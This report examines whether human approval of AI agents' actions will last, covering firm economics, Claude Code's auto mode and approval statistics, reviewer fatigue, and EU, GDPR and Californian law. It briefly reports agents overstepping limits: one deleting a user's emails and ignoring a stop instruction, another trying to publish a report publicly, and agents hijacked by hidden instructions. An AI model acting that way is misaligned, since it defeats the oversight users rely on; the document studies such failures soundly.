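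In the rebuilt workflow, some approvals become constraints that software enforces and auditors can inspect. A company could keep its service boundaries while dropping many of its human approvals. Rothschild and colleagues think most firms will limit agents to advice for now because the arrangements for trust and liability are missing. They argue from analogy and economic reasoning, and don't measure how quickly companies with approvals lose customers to companies without them.

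Competition matters most when a firm's product has to pass the human check before it reaches customers. The invoice company's manager spends two hours a month approving large payments. This costs 200 euros and customers never notice it, so a rival that dropped the approval would gain almost nothing. But nearly everything a software company sells has to pass code review, so slow reviews delay its product.

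A firm that keeps its check when rivals drop theirs isn't always at a disadvantage. In the dollar example, the check prevents $5 of loss per job and costs $0.83. If the firm bears the whole loss, the check saves it $4.17 per job, and the rivals are at a disadvantage. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, the check saves it $0.50 and leaves it $0.33 worse off per job. A firm that earns $5 per job can afford that for as long as its owners are willing, but one that earns $0.20 can't unless its customers will pay more for checked work.

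Customers will pay more for checked work only if they can tell it from unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues warn of a market in which they can't, and cheap unchecked work drives out checked work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe an extreme version of this problem, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and nobody can reliably distinguish them from the good ones. In every stable equilibrium, the machines that copy themselves too readily take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model is about self-copying machines, not firms that use human approvals, but it shows how badly a market can go wrong when buyers can't identify what they are buying.

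If a company without a human check makes 30 large payments a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it will make a wrong payment about every 33 months. It can look just as safe as a rival that checks, and slightly cheaper, for nearly three years. If errors are even rarer, the rival may close before the company without a check makes one.

The hardest case is when every firm wants the whole industry to keep its checks, but each gains by dropping its own. Suppose ten firms do the same kind of work, and each failure damages customers' trust in all ten equally. An unchecked job still causes $5 of avoidable loss, but the firm that did the job bears only $0.50 of it. The table shows one firm's cost when all ten do one job each.

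| | The other nine keep the check | The other nine drop it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps it | $0.83 | $5.33 |
| This firm drops it | $0.50 | $5.00 |

Dropping the check saves each firm $0.33 whatever the others do, so all ten drop it and each pays $5.00 instead of $0.83. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar trap between rival countries, where each country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. But safety's only effect in their formula is to slow progress, so each country would race even if it didn't care about the other. The ten firms drop the check even though they lose money from unsafe work.

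A firm that kept the check on its own would pay $5.33 a job while its rivals paid $5.00, and with thin margins it would eventually fail. A rule requiring all ten firms to check would save each of them $4.17 a job, and a large customer that refused unchecked work could have the same effect. If there were only five firms, each would bear $1 of the loss from its own unchecked job, more than the $0.83 a check costs, so each would save money by keeping the check even if the other four had dropped theirs.

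## How human approval weakens in daily use

In the examples of the break-even rule, a hypothetical reviewer caught half of an agent's harmful actions. The true share is hard to observe, because harmful actions are rare and people may never notice the ones that get through. Figures from Anthropic's Claude Code suggest that the share can be far below half when a person approves many small actions in a row. In 2026, Anthropic responded by handing most of these approvals to another AI system.

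### How approval changed in Claude Code

Claude Code writes and edits software on its user's computer, partly by running commands that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it originally needed the user's approval for every command and file change. Users who found this tiresome could confine it to a sandbox or turn off the approval prompts.

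Many users turned off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions up to early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

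The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they may seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on the study, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The comparison between new and experienced users may also partly reflect differences in the kinds of people in each group. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February averaged about five a day, and may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

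A person on the loop also depends on the agent stopping in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her and continued after she told it to stop.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests to Anthropic that the growth came not only from better models but also from users trusting the tool more and giving it bigger jobs. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

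In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in the user's place. It blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then tries another approach, and after repeated blocks the user has to decide. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic staff told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

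On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its paid individual and Team plans. Anthropic defended the decision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) with figures on how people had used the older settings.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |
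| Had at some time bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |

In late October, Anthropic began extending the same default to most Claude apps on those plans. *Permission modes*, in the product's documentation, now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Users can go back to manual approval, and employers can turn auto mode off.

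Until August, users gave up approvals by individual choice. Auto mode then became the default, which removed approvals for everyone who hadn't chosen otherwise. It also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though in February Anthropic had described an agent's own decision to stop and ask as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode may well prevent more damage than the old prompts did, but users no longer approve the actions it reviews.

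### The planted commands

A 97% approval rate could mean that users are careless or that nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic reports an experiment that can be used to distinguish these explanations. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands.

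| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The share the testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

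Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the human check added little to the machine check. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too.

The assumed values are the same as before. One action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, and a 30-second check costs $0.83. Given these results, a human check on its own prevents $1.36 of loss per action, so it still passes the break-even rule. After 50 prompts it prevents about $0.50, which is less than it costs. When added to the machine check, it prevents only about $0.06.

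A more attentive reviewer would add limited value because auto mode already stops 89% of the harmful commands. Even a perfect reviewer could prevent only another $1.10 of loss per action, so a reviewer would have to catch three-quarters of what auto mode misses to justify the check's $0.83 cost. Higher stakes would make more difference than closer attention. If a harmful action cost $1 million, the testers' six extra catches would be worth about $5.70 per action, several times the cost of the check.

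Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let the agent run for longer. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a dangerous command. Someone whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though months of harmless prompts could make them less careful than a tester on a first day. The experiment covers only the approval of a single command in the middle of a job, so it is weak evidence of how well the finance manager of the invoice company checks a large payment.

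Auto mode's 89% also depends on the choice of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, auto mode had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. They call auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

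Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and both percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, auto mode would have a lower percentage even if it were no safer.

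### Tests and surveys from outside Anthropic

Human approvers did much better in an experiment by Yan on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, including spending money and sending or deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had an AI model review the actions. A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

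Yan's counts imply that the standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested activity. Compared with the rules, individual approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more (about 60%) and the AI reviewer 14.5 points more (about 54%). The six-point gap between individual approval and the AI reviewer could easily be chance in groups of this size, so the two did about equally well.

Several things could explain why Yan's participants blocked 60% of the unrequested actions when Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain words. More than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants were often reminded that checking was worthwhile. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. That is closer to real use, where an attentive person can go weeks without finding anything wrong.

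People who are careful about other parts of the work may still approve actions without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The 61% is a rough estimate, since the sample came from social media and a paid panel and the developers described their own habits. But the survey compares two habits of the same people, so it is hard to attribute the difference to a careless minority.

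*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming their users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a harmful script. The reports don't measure how often approval prevents damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

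Other suppliers have also moved away from having users approve every step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot automatically allow actions inside a sandbox. Anthropic says sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Users of the coding agent Devin approve a plan instead of each step. ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus still requested permission with so little context that users were mostly guessing.

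Codex also has a machine check. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.8% when its automated review was on. OpenAI has since changed that review. Against the newest Claude models, 0.09% of attempts succeeded without any such check and none succeeded in auto mode. In this test, automated checks made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol but little for the Claude models, which resisted almost every attempt without them.

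### Why people become worse at overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these lapses are predictable because people who supervise an automated system for long enough lose the attention and skill the job requires. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer." They draw on research into automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill, each of which can weaken human approval without anyone deciding to remove it.

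*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a torn knee ligament from MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias, or accepting the AI's wrong answer, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance. This is a share of errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians more or less accurate overall. But it does show that trained specialists can be affected by automation bias, even when their whole task is to judge one kind of image.

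Fatigue is the most likely reason the testers' detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, though habit probably contributed. A person who has approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and so gets used to approving without reading. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they could describe paying less attention but might not recognise it at the time. If reviewers don't notice their attention slipping, telling them to concentrate will not help much.

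Giving reviewers more to read can also fail. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors that had large effects, even though they had a long list of its steps with summaries in between.

Skill declines more slowly. Catalini and colleagues describe a missing junior loop, in which beginners never become experts, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that experts lose skill too. If the payment agent now does all the matching of invoices to orders, the finance manager gets less practice at noticing odd matches. After two years she may approve a payment that she would once have questioned. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of weakened critical thinking and vigilance, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. This support is weaker than the evidence on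 bias and fatigue, because a change in brain activity during essay writing doesn't establish that an experienced reviewer catches fewer errors after a year of using agents.

There is better evidence that such skill is worth keeping. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) rated how well users understood the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions with expert users ended in verified success more than twice as often as those with novices, even though the agent did most of the work in both.

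Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and treat an approval as a sign of success. Suppose the finance manager is tired in the afternoons and approves anything with a short, confident explanation. An agent trained on her approvals would learn to write such explanations, even for payments she ought to question. This resembles the adviser optimised for acceptance, but it can happen without anyone wanting more approvals if the developers can't tell which approvals were careful.

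Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing. The February figures suggest that users do adapt to some extent, since experienced users replaced step-by-step approval with interruptions. But they have so far adapted by approving less, which does not preserve the original approval gate.

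### Rarer and better gates

Someone who expects hybrids to last can accept nearly all of this and reply that it applies to only one kind of approval. Prompts to approve commands that the user barely understands, shown a hundred times a day, were never likely to work. The same people behave differently when the decision is worth their attention. Claude Code users rejected 3% of requests to run something but 39% of plans. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

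The 39% is good evidence that people influence plans. A user who declines a plan in Claude Code can tell the agent what to change, and the agent then makes a new plan. Many rejections are probably revisions of this kind, by users who find out what they want from seeing a proposal, as Drexler expects of clients. Such revisions give users real control over the result, which a machine check can't easily replace because it has to infer what the user wants.

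This is much weaker evidence that people catch dangerous plans, because nobody in these studies planted a harmful step in a plan to see who noticed it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan, which it may not do. Plan mode is also optional, so the people who use it are likely to be those who most want to steer the agent. Once a user accepts a plan, the first option is to let the agent carry it out in auto mode. Human approval now applies to the plan rather than to each action, so its value depends on whether the user understood the plan and whether the agent keeps to it.

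Showing people fewer approval prompts does not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts had tired them. In Yan's experiment, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who had written the rules approved more of the unrequested actions than the people who faced every prompt. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133. This result counts against the idea that people are more careful when they see fewer prompts, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts made them careless, because the groups also differed in other ways.

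Changes to the reviewer's job may help more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and having them do some work without AI to stay in practice. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. The invoice company's manager would otherwise see a wrong payment only about once every three years. If the company added one harmless fake to her 30 large payments each month, about one in 31 payments she reviewed would be wrong. After a year the company would know how many of the twelve fakes she had caught, and checking them would take her less than an hour in total. The result would be only a rough measure, and she might learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at spotting real errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor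 staff.

Most of these measures make the work slower or less pleasant, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A supplier that competes on convenience has little reason to add them unless its customers ask. An employer might still use them for a few important decisions, since thirty careful approvals a month take far less time than hundreds a day.

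Developers want limits on agents even where they have stopped reading approval prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. A sandbox provides the bounds. The 84% drop in prompts came from letting the agent act freely within a service boundary, so in this case the boundary took over work from human approval. Fatigue doesn't weaken the boundary, but somebody has to set it correctly and keep it up to date.

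Some people also bring back approval when the consequences fall on others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it is sent. Anthropic makes a similar exception for organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Their terminal and VS Code sessions still start with manual approval by default.

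## Whether law and liability keep humans in place

People who expect hybrids to last think that legal duties, such as the health-privacy rules behind Anthropic's exception, will protect many other human gates. They argue that when a rule binds every competitor, keeping a human doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage, because no rival can save money by dropping one. They also argue that where no rule requires a human, firms still have a reason to have someone catch their AI's errors, because they are liable for them.

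A rule requiring human checks would help the ten firms in the example, each of which gained by dropping a check that all of them would have been better off keeping. But the example assumed that a check takes 30 seconds and catches half of the harmful actions. If the rule requires only that somebody approve each job, a firm can give its reviewer three seconds and cut the cost of a check from 83 cents to 8. Firms would then compete to spend the least on review. The rule would protect a firm from rivals that use no reviewer, but a firm that pays for careful review would still be at a disadvantage.

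### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out the best-known duty of human oversight. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it.

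Article 14, the Act's main oversight duty, mostly describes a person on the loop and does not usually require someone to approve each decision. An employer could probably comply while letting a high-risk system rank job applicants without anyone approving each ranking, provided that a capable person monitored the system and could reverse its results.

The EU AI Act requires human confirmation in a few cases. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider this requirement disproportionate.

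The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this leaves a gap, since developers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. That reading is open to dispute, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and lets them decide how to implement the oversight measures, which suggests that they must implement them.

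Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger point about agents. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent that has already sent money or deleted files may have no safe state to return to. The Act also depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing as it happens, which is difficult when several agents work together quickly.

Competence is hard for a regulator to verify. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies asked about oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Bauer explains that better paperwork would not solve the problem, because an inspector can see that a company appointed and trained somebody but not whether that person would catch an error. He adds that the Commission's draft guidelines do require more than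 a formality in one case, as a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems also leave out many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Apart from AI in regulated products, the high-risk class covers eight areas of use, including education, employment and justice. Paying suppliers is not among them, so Articles 14 and 26 give the invoice company no reason to keep the finance manager's approval.

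These duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The postponement does little to show that lawmakers are losing interest in human oversight, because Gardhouse and colleagues attribute it largely to late technical standards, and the wording of Article 14 stayed the same. But company practice can change considerably in sixteen months. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its code output in ten months, and human review became less common over that period. Companies that drop approvals before the duties apply may have to rebuild skills that their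 staff have lost.

### When a human signature does not count

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions made without people. Article 22 of the law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might hope to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign every decision.

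In its SCHUFA judgment, CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company about the data behind that information. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. But a German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself an automated decision. The law prohibits such decisions in principle, though an exception may apply.

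The ruling comes close to treating nominal human approval as no approval. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, observed that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. Evidence of how often people depart from an AI system's advice could therefore decide later cases. This gives a lender a legal reason to preserve its staff's influence over decisions as well as their formal sign-off.

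As scores improve, conscientious loan officers will depart from them less often, so a decision once left to people could become an automated one even if the officers remain careful. The CJEU set no percentage separating the two. A bank could protect itself by giving officers information that the score leaves out, such as an applicant's new job, so that they have grounds to disagree.

Article 22 also allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Suppose a lender using one of these exceptions refuses 10,000 applications a year and 2% of the applicants object. Its staff then review 200 cases instead of 10,000. They can spend far longer on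 each, but applicants who don't realise the system made a mistake will probably never object.

### California's rule on dismissals

A California law signed on 30 September 2026 is more specific about what a reviewer must do. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the result.

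The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag as grounds for dismissal. This requires a person to check the software's conclusion against other evidence before the employer can act on it. However, the reviewer already knows that conclusion, which could influence their judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement first, which would reduce this problem, but a requirement to corroborate the software's conclusion doesn't by itself require that step.

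The law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the software was one factor among several. A court could test that claim as the CJEU did, by looking at how often managers reached a different result.

The law covers few decisions. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments. The narrower version covers only decisions that can take away someone's livelihood, which is what people who expect hybrids to last usually predict. The narrowing also shows that legislators can reduce a rule's scope when employers would find it burdensome.

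In the same session, California passed a law that lets AI advise in hospitals and clinics but not replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) mentions another law that stops lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI.

### How liability changes the value of a reviewer

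A firm might keep a human even where no statute requires one, because it has to pay for harm. How much it gains from this depends on the kind of liability. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

In the earlier invented example, one action in 1,000 causes $10,000 of harm, an average of $10 per action, and a human check costs $0.83. The table shows how much liability a firm avoids per action by keeping a reviewer.

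| Legal rule | Reviewer catches 50% of harmful actions | Reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Negligence, if human review counts as reasonable care | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Negligence, if the machine alone counts as reasonable care | $0 | $0 |

Strict liability gives a firm reason to keep human reviewers who are good at catching errors, but not poor ones. A machine check that caught the same errors would benefit the firm just as much, so this incentive doesn't favour humans as such.

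If courts treat human review as reasonable care without checking its quality, the reviewer protects the firm from every claim, even if she catches almost nothing. The firm will keep her but has no reason to give her more time or training, so the review continues only as a formality. Courts can prevent this by examining whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to refuse, which would bring the result closer to that under strict liability.

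The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, this person absorbs the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. If the finance manager approves a fraudulent payment in one second, both the company and the supplier of the agent can blame her because her name is on it. A firm that wants someone to blame has a reason to keep a human gate, and that reason does not weaken as AI improves. But this requires only her signature, which she could give without influencing any payment.

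If courts come to accept that relying on the machine alone is reasonable care, a human reviewer will no longer protect the firm from liability and may add to it. Suppose the machine makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions, and the reviewer catches half of those but wrongly overrides two correct actions in every 1,000. If her mistakes are as harmful as the machine's, she raises the number of harmful mistakes from 1 to 2.5 per 1,000 actions. A lawyer for an injured customer would ask why the firm let her override the machine.

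### Who pays when an agent fails

All these calculations depend on which firm bears the loss. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises on contracts for AI agents, reports that suppliers still sell most agents under standard software agreements, which typically promise that the software will be available but not that it will do the job correctly. The customer therefore bears the cost if an agent makes a wrong payment, which is one reason human verification remains important. The lawyers suggest that suppliers take responsibility for the result, as outsourcing companies do, or at least commit to measures such as error rates.

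A change of contract could affect the finance manager's work as much as a better model. With the earlier figures, she should check payments above about 13,300 euros if her company bears the whole loss. If the supplier agreed to refund 80% of any wrong payment, that limit would rise to about 66,700 euros. The supplier would then have most of the incentive to prevent errors, and might improve the agent or refuse refunds unless the customer kept a human check.

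American courts have begun to consider whether suppliers can be liable whatever their contracts say. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday for discrimination over its software, which screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had been the employers' agent in the legal sense, acting on their behalf. The ruling did not establish that the software had discriminated. If claims like this succeed, suppliers and employers will both have reason to prevent errors, though not necessarily by using people.

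In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. As Bauer explains, the directive introduces duties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It compensates individuals, so the invoice company couldn't use it to recover a wrong payment. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made other claims over AI easier to prove, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has not replaced it. European law will therefore put pressure on AI makers before it does much to change the liability of the firms that use AI.

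### What the human is for

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person is supposed to do. The person might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, slow the process, explain a decision, answer for it, or treat those it affects with respect. These jobs need different people, because anyone can slow a process down but correcting a specialist system takes skill, time and information.

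The distinction also helps to predict which gates will last. Error correction becomes less valuable as AI makes fewer errors, but a worker who has just lost a job may still want to hear the reasons from a person, however accurate the software was. California's law serves both purposes, because the reviewer corrects errors and the written notice to the employee must name a human contact who can provide more information. Better AI would weaken the case for the reviewer but hardly change the case for the contact.

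Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to oversight rules on more basic grounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight then makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt flawed systems they could not otherwise defend. It also shifts responsibility from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

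If Green is right, requiring human review can speed up automation, because an agency that could not cite a human reviewer in defending its algorithm might decide not to use it. The experiments on approving agents' actions support him only in part. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but Yan's participants blocked more than half of the unrequested actions, so some oversight works. Green's remedy allows for this by requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight is effective. Some forms of human review would pass that test, and some algorithms would never be used.

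### Law that removes the human

Legislators and courts can also remove human checks. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects the directors of American companies to need less human verification as machines overtake specialists. In his example of a company whose software prepares tax returns, the board might at first have to decide whether human specialists should check the software's updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, he thinks directors could meet their legal duties by ensuring it stays better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date.

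The comparison overstates the software's reliability, because anyone can confirm a calculator's answer and a fraudster can't manipulate it into giving a different one. A board that relies on tax software would need somebody to keep testing it against good human work to know that it still outperforms specialists. Fagan's argument is more convincing as a forecast of what courts will accept, because courts judge care partly by the available alternatives.

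Some laws require humans regardless of how well machines perform. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and Fagan notes that this limitation exists across American jurisdictions. But he describes a possible way around it, in which a founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that binds it to follow an AI tool's decisions, and then withdraws. A model law on such companies would dissolve one that had no members for 90 days, but that provision is not mandatory.

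Others want the law to take humans out of some decisions altogether. Fagan cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who argues that human oversight of such decisions causes more problems than it solves. If human reviewers make a service slower, more expensive and less accurate, a rule that keeps them in place harms the people it is meant to serve. The argument is strongest for frequent decisions with measurable results, because those are the only ones where anyone can show that the reviewers do more harm than good.

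In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Karnofsky expected developers to drop human reviews in this way. The system's service is still limited to renewing certain medicines, and it may not start new treatments.

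A record of 250 cases is long enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, there would be a 78% chance that none appeared among the first 250. Even a record with no errors would rule out only error rates above roughly 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The pilot could still be worthwhile if patients otherwise run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor. Legislation is not moving in one direction, since Utah removed the need for a doctor's approval in the same year that California passed a law to protect clinicians' judgement.

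### Paying for a human who can still catch errors

If regulators can't tell whether experts are competent, clients might pay for competence through contracts. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers a provider that promises clients a fixed sum if its AI-assisted work fails. A provider whose experts still catch the AI's mistakes expects to pay out less often, so it can afford a promise that would ruin a provider whose experts only sign off on the AI's work.

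Let *v* be the value of the job, *θ* the probability that the client can prove a failure, and *m* the multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. The promised sum *L* has to satisfy

*v* ÷ *θ* ≤ *L* ≤ *m* × *v*,

and it can't exceed the money the provider is able to pay. For a job worth 100,000 euros with a 60% chance of proof, the provider must promise at least 167,000 euros for the client to recover its loss on average. If courts enforce only the actual loss, *m* is 1 and the limit is 100,000, so no promise is large enough. The problem grows if the client checks the work with an AI system built on the same foundation model. If shared errors lower the chance of proof to 45%, the sum rises to 222,000 euros.

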